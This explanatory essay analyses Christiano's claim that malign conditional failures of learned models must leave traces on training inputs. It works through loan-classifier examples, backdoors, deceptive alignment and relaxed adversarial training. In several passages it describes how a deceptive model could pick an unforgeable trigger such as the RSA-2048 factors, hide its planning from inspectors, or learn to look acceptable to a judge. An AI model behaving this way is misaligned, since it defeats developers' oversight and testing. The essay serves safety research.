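# Whether testing on the training distribution can reveal conditional failures of learned models

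## The claim and the terms needed to state it

A machine-learning model has a *conditional failure* when it works well on almost every input but badly on inputs that share a particular property. Such failures are a safety problem because developers judge a model mostly by testing it on inputs like those in its training, which may rarely or never have that property. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI and a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), suggested that the most worrying conditional failures must still leave some trace in what a model does on its training inputs. He made the suggestion in a short passage that can be read in more than one way.

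Suppose a bank trains a classifier to approve or refuse loan applications, and it works well except on applications dated 29 February, nearly all of which it gets wrong. Before using it, the bank tests it on 10,000 other applications from the same files. If the files cover 2021 to 2023, the test won't reveal this failure, because those years had no 29 February. If they cover 2020 to 2023, one day in 1,461 is a leap day, so the test will include about seven of these applications, and the classifier will get most of them wrong. Someone who sorts the mistakes by date may spot the pattern, but it almost certainly won't be noticeable in the overall score.

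### Training, testing and averages

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. Training sets these weights. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a cycle of two passes, repeated for each batch of examples. In the forward pass, the system makes a prediction for each example and compares it with the correct answer. The difference is the *loss* on that example, and the system combines the losses into one total for the batch. In the backward pass, the system calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the total, and moves the weight in that direction. A multiplier called the *learning rate* controls how far the weight moves.

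This procedure is called gradient descent. Because it lowers the total loss, a rare kind of example has little effect unless the loss on it is very large. An application that never appears in a batch adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model would have done with it.

Large language models go through the same cycle. In the first stage, the correct answer is the next word in a huge body of text. Later stages use example conversations and rewards for good responses. The *training distribution* is the mix of inputs that training draws from across all these stages.

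Low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, since a network can memorise some of them, so developers hold data back for testing. The page *peril of overfitting* in Google's machine-learning course describes the usual practice of dividing a data set into a training set and a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A test on fresh inputs from the training distribution is an *in-distribution test*. The test on the bank's 10,000 applications is an example. A standard safety evaluation is often not an in-distribution test, because its designers write prompts to resemble misuse or awkward situations, and such inputs may have appeared in training in different proportions or not at all.

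Even a proper in-distribution test usually ends in an average, and averages are bad at showing conditional failures. Let *p* be the share of inputs that have some property, *a* the error rate on those inputs and *b* the error rate on the rest. Then

overall error = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

If the bank's classifier errs on 5% of ordinary applications and 95% of leap-day ones, and *p* is 1/1,461, its overall error is about 5.06%, compared with 5% for a classifier with no leap-day fault. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, starts from the general problem that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare events that do serious harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues observe in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behaviours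 will occur among billions of queries a day.

### Shifts, triggers and two kinds of failure

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it later meets. On 29 February 2024 the bank's classifier meets an extreme shift, because every application that day has a property that hardly any training application had. The post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argues that good average behaviour in training is guaranteed to carry over to deployment only if both draw on the same distribution. Being sure of that would seem to require that the two have no detectable differences, but the date alone distinguishes them. The same concern motivates *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which studies outputs that are too improbable for random sampling to measure but that a shift can make much more likely.

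The property that sets off a conditional failure is its *trigger*. If someone planted the trigger, the failure is a *backdoor*. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger, and much as before on ordinary inputs. An attacker can plant one by changing the weights directly or by slipping examples into the training data, which is the "poisoning" that *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* considers. Poisoning usually puts the trigger into the training distribution, if only in the attacker's few examples, while an edit to the weights need not.

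*Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it expects to be able to act differently later. Its trigger would be some clue that training is over. The Alignment Research Center treats it as a special kind of backdoor, produced by ordinary training rather than by an attacker, so nobody has a record of the trigger. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that the date is an obvious candidate for the clue, since a model trained on a lot of web text can use dates to tell old material from new.

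Christiano distinguishes between benign and malign failures. In a *benign failure*, the system meets something new, does not know how to handle it and performs badly. The failure still counts as benign if an outside attacker benefits from it, and it can be dangerous when the stakes are high. In a *malign failure*, the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended.

The loan classifier could fail in either way. If the unfamiliar date just disrupts its calculations, its answers on 29 February will be erratic, and a fair number will be right by luck. To be wrong on nearly every application, as in the example above, it has to judge each applicant's credit as accurately as on any other day and then give the opposite answer. A bank's classifier hardly has goals, but this second failure has the same structure as a malign one, since the skill is intact but directed at the wrong end.

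Christiano concedes that the distinction is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies that prediction. A slight error in the prediction is only incompetence, but it will make the search optimize hard for the wrong goal.

### Christiano's claim in its setting

Christiano's 2018 essay is about worst-case performance. Good average performance on the training distribution is not enough if a powerful system can do irreversible damage quickly, so Christiano considers three ways to improve its worst-case behaviour. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs on which the first fails, and the first is then trained to handle them correctly. However long the search runs, it will probably miss some failures. Verification aims to certify that no input produces bad behaviour. Such certificates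 are extremely hard to obtain for any interesting model, and it is unclear what property they should certify. Transparency means understanding what goes on inside the model.

Christiano makes the claim in his discussion of transparency, after telling a story he calls weird. Aliens have run human evolution as a project to train a mathematician. They take some humans out of the simulation and give them problems, which the humans always solve. From this behaviour, the aliens might conclude that humans always solve the problems they are given. If the aliens looked inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans solve the problems only because they believe they will die otherwise, and that they would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

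Christiano expects the same dynamic in messier, more practical cases. If a model would fail malignly under some conditions, in some sense "the model must be testing those conditions during training". He argues that gradient descent can make part of a model competent only by running it on training inputs, so a malign failure "needs to use a code path that gets run on the training distribution".

From this Christiano infers that one can look at a model's "behavior on actual training data" instead of analysing the model in the abstract. He can hardly be recommending ordinary testing, because the aliens did ordinary testing and it misled them. The word "behavior" is unfortunate because it makes the advice sound like that when read out of context.

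Two procedures therefore need separate names, though both can use the same training inputs. A *behavioural test* examines only the model's outputs. *Internal inspection* examines the weights or the *activations*, the values the network computes in producing an output from a given input. Christiano's claim supports internal inspection, but it does not imply that a behavioural test on training inputs would find a conditional failure.

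Christiano also hedged the claim heavily. Both of its main statements include the phrase "some sense", and he warned that the whole discussion was "extremely subtle" and easy to get wrong without more precision. The claim did not cover every failure, and he thought the prospects were much better for malign failures in models trained by gradient descent than for benign failures, or for failures in arbitrary models.

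Some readers have taken the passage to make a stronger claim. A later forum question, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, restates it as a conjecture that an agent too far from its training distribution to stay aligned will not act intelligently either. One respondent flatly rejects this conjecture but agrees with the original passage that any working cognitive machinery must be doing its job on the training distribution. The respondent adds that the machinery need not aim at the same goal elsewhere. Christiano had already corrected a similar misreading in the comments on the essay, where a reader thought the argument assumed that models do not generalise beyond their training data.

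### Three readings

The simplest reading of "testing those conditions during training" is that the conditions came up in training. On this *exposure reading*, a model that fails under a condition must have met that condition in training. A behavioural test would then be enough in principle, because fresh inputs from the training distribution would eventually include the condition and the outputs would show the failure. Internal inspection could help to explain the failure but would not be needed to discover it. For the bank, the exposure reading implies that a large enough test finds the fault if the files run from 2020 to 2023, and that the classifier could not have acquired the fault if they run from 2021 to 2023.

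The *checking reading* drops the requirement that the condition ever occurred. The model must check for the condition on training inputs, but it may never find it. In that case, a behavioural test on those inputs would reveal nothing, however large the test, because the model would give the same outputs as one with no check. The check would still be there for internal inspection to find on every input.

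*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example of this kind. A model uses the dates on newspaper articles in its input to determine whether it is 2032 yet. It behaves exactly as its developers want until then, when it starts doing something completely different. To expose this through outputs, a tester has to produce an input that the model classifies as coming from 2032. Changing the dates on old articles may not be enough, since other details will show that the articles are older. Someone who inspects the model's internals might find the branch itself, and could then try to remove it.

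In the bank's classifier, the check would be an internal value that represents whether the date is 29 February. The classifier would compute it for every application from 2021 to 2023, and it would always indicate "no". The strength of the checking reading depends on how strictly "check" is defined. The classifier might contain a distinct leap-day detector, or it might add up weighted numbers for day, month, income and debt so that only a 29 combined with a 2 pushes the sum past a threshold. The network would compute this sum for every input, and in a loose sense the sum "tests" for the leap day, though no part of the network is dedicated to detecting it. A distinct detector would be much easier to find by inspecting the network.

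On the *machinery reading*, the parts of the model that produce a competent failure must also be active on training inputs. This reading concerns the source of the competence and leaves open whether the model checks for the condition on those inputs. A behavioural test would show only the good use of those parts. Researchers inspecting the model's internals could study the parts at length on ordinary inputs, without having to guess the trigger, and might learn what else the model can do.

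In the loan classifier that reverses its answers, the relevant machinery is the part that estimates credit risk. It runs on every application in the files, so an inspector could hope to find it there. But a sound classifier also has such a part. The fault is the reversal, and the machinery reading implies that an inspector could see it only if the machinery behind the reversal also does something when the answers are not being reversed. The reading implies nothing about the erratic version of the fault, because that version involves no competence. The respondent in the forum thread draws a similar boundary, saying that if an arbitrary backdoor's machinery never does anything on the training distribution, there is very little hope of detecting it by inspection before someone has seen an example of the trigger.

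### Absent, rare, or only described

Training data can contain a condition often, rarely or not at all. In the files from 2020 to 2023, the leap day is present but rare, so it will help to collect more data, sort the results by date, or test extra applications from that day. In the files from 2021 to 2023, the leap day is absent, and drawing more samples from them will never produce it. A tester then has to think of the condition and construct an input that meets it.

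The difficulty of producing an input that triggers the failure varies enormously. Making a convincing document from 2032 is much harder than typing 29 February into a form. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a case, which it credits to Christiano, where the tester has no practical way to produce the input. The model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number set as a public challenge. Nobody was known to have found those factors when the post appeared. The model could recognise them with one multiplication, while the tester would have to discover them.

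A language model may have read about a condition that it never encountered in training. For example, if the bank replaced its classifier with a language model, that model might never have handled a leap-day application but have read articles about software that breaks on leap days. Reading such an article is not exposure in the sense used above, because it does not put the model in the situation that sets off the failure, but it may still enable the model to recognise that situation. Similarly, the model in Hilton's example has some notion of what receiving information from the future would mean, although its training data all come from the past. The articles do not help a behavioural test find the failure, but they may help internal inspection, because an inspector can run them through the model and see which activations respond to the idea of a leap day.

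Whether an input belongs to the training distribution can also depend on the stage of training. The data used to train a language model to predict text may include thousands of documents dated 29 February, while the data developers later use to train it to refuse harmful requests may include none. A tester who samples only from the later data would never see that date.

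## The argument from how gradient descent builds a model

Christiano had one main reason to expect a malign failure to leave traces on training inputs, and it concerns where a model's abilities come from. The essay covers it in a few sentences. Written out step by step, it runs like this:

1. A network starts with random weights and can do nothing useful. Whatever competence it ends up with comes from gradient descent.
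2. Gradient descent moves a weight only if moving it would change the loss on training inputs.
3. A part of the network that does nothing on any training input has no effect on the loss. Training never shapes that part, so it stays about as useless as it was at the start.
4. A malign failure takes competence, because the model has to do something bad and do it well.
5. Therefore the parts that do the work in a malign failure must also do something on training inputs.

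This conclusion is only the machinery reading. None of the steps implies that the condition ever came up in training, so they don't support the exposure reading. The checking reading needs an extra premise that whatever switches the machinery from good use to bad is itself a learned part and, like any other, has to run on training inputs. Christiano doesn't argue for that premise in the passage.

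The third step is also weaker than it looks. Christiano wrote that a part can't be intelligent if it "never (or very rarely)" does anything in training, but for a large model "very rarely" has to mean extremely rarely. If training covers ten trillion words, gradient descent still has ten million chances to improve a part that is active on one word in a million.

### A unit that never fires

The third step is easy to check by hand in a small enough network. Many networks use a component called a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (the *bias*), then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

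Suppose the bank's loan classifier contains one such unit with two inputs. *Day* is 1 if the application carries the 29th of a month and 0 otherwise, and *month* is 1 for February and 0 otherwise. The unit computes

z = 1 × day + 1 × month − 1.5, and outputs h = max(0, z).

On 29 February, z and h are both 0.5. On every other date, z is −0.5 or lower and h is zero. The rest of the classifier produces a credit score r, and the final score is s = r + v × h, where the outgoing weight v is −4. The bank approves an application if s is above zero. The unit therefore takes 2 points off the score of every leap-day application and doesn't change scores on other days.

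Say that the random starting weights happened to produce this unit, and that the bank now trains on its files from 2021 to 2023. Let the loss on an application be ½(s − y)², where y is 1 for a good borrower and −1 for a bad one. Write g for a number that is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is not. The gradients on the unit's weights are then

- outgoing weight: (s − y) × h
- weight from *day*: (s − y) × v × g × day
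- weight from *month*: (s − y) × v × g × month
- bias: (s − y) × v × g.

Suppose a good borrower applies on 29 March and has a credit score r of 0.8. The correct answer is 1, so the error is −0.2 and gradient descent corrects the rest of the classifier. But h and g are both zero on that date, so all four gradients are zero. The same is true for every other application in the files, so the unit's weights are unchanged after a million batches.

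Training on one leap-day application is enough to remove the fault. If the same borrower applies on 29 February 2024 and the bank trains on the result, s is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and the error is −2.2. The gradient on the weight from *day* is −2.2 × −4 = 8.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights from *day* and *month* both drop from 1 to 0.12, and the bias drops from −1.5 to −2.38. On the next leap day, z will be 0.12 + 0.12 − 2.38 = −2.14, so the unit will not activate.

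Without such an example, only *weight decay* weakens the unit. Weight decay is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.01, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999. After 1,000 steps, the weights are about 37% of their original size. The unit's leap-day output has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18, and its effect on the score has gone from −2 to about −0.27, so the borrower with a score of 0.8 now gets the loan.

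So training does not build a silent part, but it does not remove one either. That matters if the fault came from somewhere else.

The fault above is crude because it refuses nearly everyone on leap days, but a small change makes it reverse every answer instead. Suppose the credit score r lies between −1 and 1, and the fault uses two units, one with the total r + 3 × day + 3 × month − 5 and the other with the total day + month − 1. Both output zero on ordinary dates. On 29 February they output r + 1 and 1. If their outgoing weights are −2 and 2, the final score is r − 2(r + 1) + 2, which is −r. All the skill lies in computing the credit score, which the classifier does for every application, and the two units that reverse it never fire in training.

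Gradient descent could not have fitted those weights on files without a leap day, and they are unlikely to arise by chance. But an attacker who can edit the weights could insert them directly, and the argument does not apply in that case.

In a real network, a silent unit in a later layer can start firing as training continues, because training changes the earlier units that feed into it. Many language models also use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which leave a small gradient where ReLU leaves none. Still, researchers have found units in language models that stay silent on large samples of text.

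### Two exchanges about the argument

The reader whom Christiano corrected under the 2018 essay had raised the serious objection that looking at training data alone is enough only if the system won't generalise well beyond that data. The reader had some sympathy for this assumption but little confidence in it, especially for a system with general intelligence.

Christiano replied that the argument makes no such assumption. The parts of a model that exhibit intelligence have to do something on the training distribution, because optimising for good performance there is "the only mechanism that makes the model intelligent". This doesn't limit where the model can later use that intelligence, just as practising chess at only one club doesn't stop a player from playing equally well in the park.

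The reader accepted this and traced the misunderstanding to the essay's statement that behaviour "can only be intelligent when it is exercised on the training distribution". Christiano was referring to the inputs on which training developed the behaviour, but the statement is easy to read as being about the model's current input.

The reply did not address the reader's other worry, that even if all the relevant machinery runs on training inputs, inspection tools aren't guaranteed to show every possible failure in a form people understand. On this view, transparency makes a system safer but doesn't provide a worst-case guarantee.

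*Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* repeated the misreading in 2023 by conjecturing that an agent too far from its training to stay aligned won't act intelligently either. The post called this the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture" and meant it to cover agents trained with an aligned loss function, which scores good behaviour well. If the conjecture were true, every failure outside the training distribution would be benign, and much alignment research would be unnecessary.

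The questioner found the conjecture plausible but wanted a counterexample, and asked whether an agent that fights for one army could end up in unfamiliar surroundings, defect to another army and keep its fighting skills.

The respondent who rejected the conjecture agreed that a model uses the same machinery in training and in deployment, but denied that this machinery must pursue the same goal in new conditions, or any goal related to the loss function. A loss function ranks policies by their behavior on the inputs it scores, so two policies that behave identically on those inputs get the same rank, even if one would pursue a different goal in unfamiliar conditions. The model's capabilities have to come from training, but training may not have determined what the model uses them for.

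Another commenter pointed out that experimenters had already built agents of this sort, though only in toy environments. One agent learned to play the video game CoinRun by running to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and kept doing so after the experimenters moved the coin. The questioner took this to mean that the answer was yes. So the conjecture is false, but the five steps do not depend on it.

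### The factors of RSA-2048

The prime factors of RSA-2048, Christiano's example of a trigger that no tester can produce, are a harder case for all three readings. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, and its makers did not publish its two prime factors. Someone may factor it one day, and a model in use at the time could start to misbehave when the factors appear in its input.

That day had not come by 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on RSA encryption. The largest such number anyone had publicly factored had 896 bits, and the site estimated that factoring RSA-2048, which has 2,048 bits, would be roughly 35 billion times as difficult by the best standard method. The record has been rising, though. RSA-260, which has 862 bits, was the largest ever factored when Scientific American reported on it, and two larger ones have been factored since.

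AI has started to help with such attacks. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two methods that agents found with the help of cryptographers, neither of which threatens 2,048-bit keys. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

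The exposure reading can't explain this model, because nobody has the factors and so no training set contains them. If gradient descent can produce such a model, the exposure reading is false.

Ordinary training does seem unable to build a dedicated branch for the factors, because the branch would be inactive on every training input, like the leap-day unit, and the 617 digits would have to arise by chance. But a capable model could use the factors as a signal without such a branch. If it had learned about RSA-2048 from web text and aimed to change its behaviour only once it was sure training was over, it could work out that no tester can fake the factors and choose them as its signal. This requires the ability to plan, which training develops for other reasons.

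On the checking reading, the model must look for the factors in every training input and find none. If it does so literally, the check is there for an inspector to find. awestover's *low vs high stakes alignment* makes this point with a similar trigger, the solution to a logic puzzle that may be too hard for anyone to solve. An overseer who finds an instruction telling the model to kill all humans if it sees the solution can object to that instruction without being able to solve the puzzle.

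But the model could multiply only when its input contains two very long numbers. On ordinary text, the only part of this mechanism that runs is a test for long numbers, which a harmless model may well have too. A model triggered by news of the factorisation does even less. It processes its input as any language model does, and none of that processing is specific to RSA-2048 until the news appears.

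The argument is strongest when read as a claim about machinery. Reading numbers, multiplying them and carrying out a harmful plan are all skills, and according to the third step, training must have exercised them. This limits even the example, because a model that never practised anything like exact multiplication of two 300-digit numbers could probably not verify the factors without a calculator or some other tool. An inspector who studied the machinery on training inputs would see arithmetic, reading and planning, but would still need to find out what the planning is for.

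RSA-2048 is one example from a large family of triggers that are easier to recognise than to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds a harder kind, where the tester doesn't know whether a triggering input exists. Its example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved at the time. With RSA-2048, an adversary can show that the factors exist, because mathematicians know that the number isn't prime.

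### Four difficulties

Unlike the model that picks RSA-2048 as its signal, a general planner may have no plan to misbehave during training. It may behave well throughout training, then meet a new situation and conclude that a harmful action now serves its goals better. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to reason or learned more about its circumstances. An overseer would have to establish both that the model behaves acceptably now and that it will continue to do so in every situation it might meet.

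This refutes the exposure reading and the checking reading, since the condition was never in the training data and the model never checked for it. The machinery reading still holds, because the planner was active on every training input. The best reply on Christiano's behalf is that the planner's aims were active too. In the story of the aliens, the humans may never have considered escape, but an inspector could have found, at any point, their belief that they would die if they refused to solve the problems, and predicted the rest from it.

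With that reply, however, the inspector has to predict from the model's aim what it would do in circumstances that the training data do not contain, and Christiano had hoped that looking at actual training data would reduce the need for such abstract analysis. The aim may also be hard to find. One sceptic imagined a system that spends 99% of its thinking on behaving exactly as a safe system would and 1% on looking for an opportunity to do something else. The 1% runs on training inputs, as the last three steps all require, but there might be so many ways to hide it that only a complete understanding of the model would reveal it.

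A model can fail under a particular condition without containing any test for that condition. Suppose that in the bank's files from 2021 to 2023, customers with long account histories always have low debts, so the classifier learns to favour long histories without using the debt figures. In 2024 the bank takes over a rival whose longest-standing customers owe a great deal, and the classifier approves them with full confidence. It is applying the same rule as before, and nothing in it detects takeovers or anything that goes with them.

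This is the worst case for the checking reading, because the model isn't "testing those conditions" in any useful sense. The exposure reading also fails. The machinery reading clearly holds, because the computation that causes the failure runs on every application. An inspector might notice that the classifier rewards long histories and see the danger without thinking of a takeover.

Training inputs alone may not be enough to reveal it, though. In those files, an activation that rises with account history also rises as debts fall, so watching it on ordinary applications doesn't show which of the two it tracks. The inspector has to trace the weights back to the input fields, or change one field and leave the other alone. The second method creates an application unlike any in the files, so it tests the model outside the training distribution.

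One commenter in the 2023 thread gave a more general form of this objection. Any model relies on various abstractions that hold in training. Some may fail as soon as the model leaves the training distribution, while others hold further outside it. Nothing guarantees that the abstractions its alignment depends on will hold as far outside the distribution as those its abilities depend on.

Another commenter thought the system could simply be shut down whenever it leaves the training distribution. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical inputs, can flag inputs that compress badly. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit by mistake would see daylight and open sky, fail to compress them well, and stop. But a new machine on the factory floor, with AI features of its own, might look ordinary enough to compress well, even though the robot has never worked beside another AI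 system. An input can also compress to the wrong point, so that the system treats a new situation as a familiar one and raises no alarm.

Parts of a language model that form in one stage of training may be inactive in the next. Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with a language model that first learned from novels, court reports and much else, and then trains it on polite conversations about loans. The novels gave the model some skill at portraying swindlers. If the parts behind that skill are inactive during the loan conversations, the bank's training can't change them, for the same reason that it couldn't change the leap-day unit.

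Weight decay won't remove them either, because later stages often use small learning rates. At a rate of 0.00001, with the same decay setting as before, 10,000 further steps shrink each weight by about 0.1%.

This undermines the machinery reading only for an inspector who looks at data from the last stage alone. The reading still holds over all stages together, because the model used those parts when it was learning from novels. The inspector could therefore test the model on the early data too, but that may mean trillions of words, and a company that adapts someone else's model may have no access to them. Where earlier versions of the model survive, a developer can also search those. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests a binary search for the version in which the unacceptable behaviour first appeared, followed by retraining from just before it.

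The person who posed the Aligned or Benign Conjecture noticed another gap in it. A network may have components that are very good at particular tasks, and a situation that is new to the agent as a whole may be familiar to each of them. Suppose the bank's language model can write persuasive letters and can also work out which documents a loan officer will check, but never used one skill to help with the other in training. If a new request leads it to combine them, it may commit fraud competently using only well-practised skills.

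Here the machinery reading is still true but much less useful. Christiano said that a malign failure needs a "code path" that runs in training, but in this case the model ran every part of the path on training inputs without ever running the whole path.

The best reply applies the third step to the connection itself. If the model can reliably combine skills that it has never combined before, it must have a general mechanism for doing so, and that mechanism must have had practice on other combinations. Without it, the parts would fit together only by luck, and the fraud would probably be clumsy. Inspectors could plausibly examine the general mechanism instead of every combination, which would be impractical because 1,000 components make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. However, turning a skill to a new use can take very little wiring, since two units are enough to reverse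 the loan classifier.

### Relaxed adversarial training

If competent failures depend on machinery that runs in training, a developer might be able to find and remove them without producing the trigger. *Relaxed adversarial training* is a proposal for doing this. The adversary only has to describe an input on which the model misbehaves, whereas ordinary adversarial training requires the input itself. In Christiano's example, the description could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which an adversary can write without knowing the factors.

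Christiano set two conditions for these descriptions, which are called *pseudo-inputs* in the proposal. It must be easy enough for a model to avoid behaving unacceptably on all of them, and if the model does behave unacceptably on any, it must be easy for the adversary to find one. The first condition rules out descriptions on which every model would fail. For example, "an input that contains X" is allowed, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because the description itself specifies the failure.

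The post on relaxed adversarial training turns this into an estimate of risk. For a description α,

chance of unacceptable behaviour ≈ the largest value of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α).

P(α) is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description. For "dated 29 February" it is about 1/1,461, so if the classifier errs on 95% of such applications, the product of the two probabilities is about 0.00065. Training penalises the model in proportion to this product, so likely triggers count for more than unlikely ones. The product can't exceed the true risk, and equals it when the description covers every bad input. "Any input at all" always covers them, but it gives the judge no help with the original problem.

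The second probability is difficult to estimate because someone has to judge what the model would do if it saw the factors, without having such an input to try. Under the proposal, an *amplified* version of the model makes this judgement. This is the model with more resources and, at least at the beginning, with humans involved. The post argues that the task may be manageable because a property that the model has no information about and can't test for should not affect its behaviour. The judge then needs to consider only the properties that can affect the model's behaviour, and an amplified model should have information about all of those.

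This argument applies the checking reading in practice, so it has the same problem with broken coincidences. The takeover of the rival bank changes how often the loan classifier goes wrong, although the classifier has no way to detect a takeover. A judge who considered only what the classifier tests for would miss this effect. The argument works better for a deceptive model, which has to recognise its opportunity in order to act on it.

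In a more direct version, the adversary describes or sets an internal state instead of an input. To test the loan classifier, an inspector could take an application from 3 May and force the leap-day unit's output from 0 to 0.5. The borrower's score would fall from 0.8 to −1.2, revealing the fault without any application from 29 February. This works even for a unit that is inactive in training, provided the inspector thinks to try it.

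A commenter on the RSA-2048 example similarly suggested that if the model contains a circuit for "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad", an adversary with limited power to alter the model could easily turn it into "do bad". The same commenter warned of false alarms, because a safe model may have a circuit that predicts what a hostile opponent will do, and tampering with it could make the model look hostile. Another participant added that a model could implement its check in an obscure form, and that telling whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such obscurity.

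Training against the inspector's findings might supply one. A commenter on the relaxed adversarial training post worried that a model trained to satisfy the judge could learn to look acceptable without being acceptable, making its bad behaviour harder to detect. The post's author agreed that this was a main concern, but answered that the judge has to work only until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, the problem is the familiar one of overfitting to an imperfect signal.

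Christiano had been more cautious in 2018. He warned that many rounds of training might remove the failures that people can understand and leave the ones they can't. If developers have any doubt about their methods and find one potential catastrophe during inspection, he advised them to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than train the problem away and carry on. awestover concedes that the defenders may not be able to win even the relaxed game, and suggests falling back on a fast detector for catastrophic actions that runs while the model is in use and may raise a few false alarms.

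## What a clean test result shows about rare failures

Suppose a developer runs a model on 10,000 inputs and finds nothing wrong with any of the outputs. This puts an easily calculated limit on how often the model can fail on similar inputs, but it doesn't show that the model never fails.

### How much a clean test rules out

Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random input. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

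chance of at least one failure in n tests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same formula gives the chance that a test includes a rare condition. If the bank's files run from 2020 to 2023, one application in 1,461 is dated February 29. A test on 1,000 random applications has about a 50% chance of including one, and a test on 10,000 has a 99.9% chance.

After n tests with no failures, the usual upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.0003, or about one failure in 3,300 inputs.

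This bound means only that a model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such tests. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, but that chance would depend on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

A bound of one failure in 3,300 queries is a weak guarantee for a widely used model. At a billion queries a day, it allows about 300,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests.

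Real tests often provide a weaker guarantee than this because their inputs aren't independent. If a developer writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, and the model treats all the rewordings alike, the test has 100 independent inputs and the bound is 3%. Graders also miss failures. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies only to the distribution the inputs came from.

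### Why training can include a condition that a test misses

A condition that occurs once in ten million inputs will appear about 100 times in a billion training examples, which gives gradient descent about 100 opportunities to shape how the model responds to it. The chance that a test on 10,000 inputs includes the condition even once is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. If the model then receives a billion queries a day, it will encounter the condition about 100 times on the first day.

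So even if the exposure reading were true, it would give a tester little help. It implies that the condition is somewhere in the training distribution, but not that a test of practical size will include it. The tester needs 30 million inputs to have a 95% chance of drawing the condition at least once.

Encountering the condition 100 times in training may not remove the failure. One leap-day application was enough to disable the faulty unit in the loan classifier, but it came with the correct answer and the learning rate was high. If an attacker planted the 100 examples, the model learns the failure from them. If the examples are documents that a language model only learned to predict, they may have no effect on how it acts when it encounters the condition itself.

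A developer could avoid the sampling problem by running the finished model on every training input. The forward passes alone would take roughly a third of the computation used in training. For a language model, though, the developer would also have to generate and grade a billion responses. The model may also have memorised good answers to the 100 examples that matter, in which case it would pass on those and fail on new inputs with the same property.

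### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The formulas so far assume that an input either always causes a failure or never does. But language models usually choose each word at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt may produce 1,000 harmless responses and then a harmful one. A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because it's an unlikely response to an ordinary input.

Suppose model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Both fail in 1% of responses overall, so a test with one response per prompt can't distinguish them. If the tester instead takes ten prompts and samples 1,000 responses to each, model B will fail about 100 times, but model A has a 90% chance of never failing. A model with a trigger is like model A, so repeating a prompt that doesn't contain the trigger won't reveal it.

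Model B's kind of failure is common. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open-weight models, without trying to trick them into answering. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

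The same study also shows how much the exact input matters. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A tester may therefore measure the risk for one wording precisely and still know little about the risk for another.

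### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An ordinary test records whether each response was bad, but not how likely a bad response was. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that a random response to it shows the behaviour in question. Even if every response in a test was fine, some queries may have been much more likely than others to produce a bad one.

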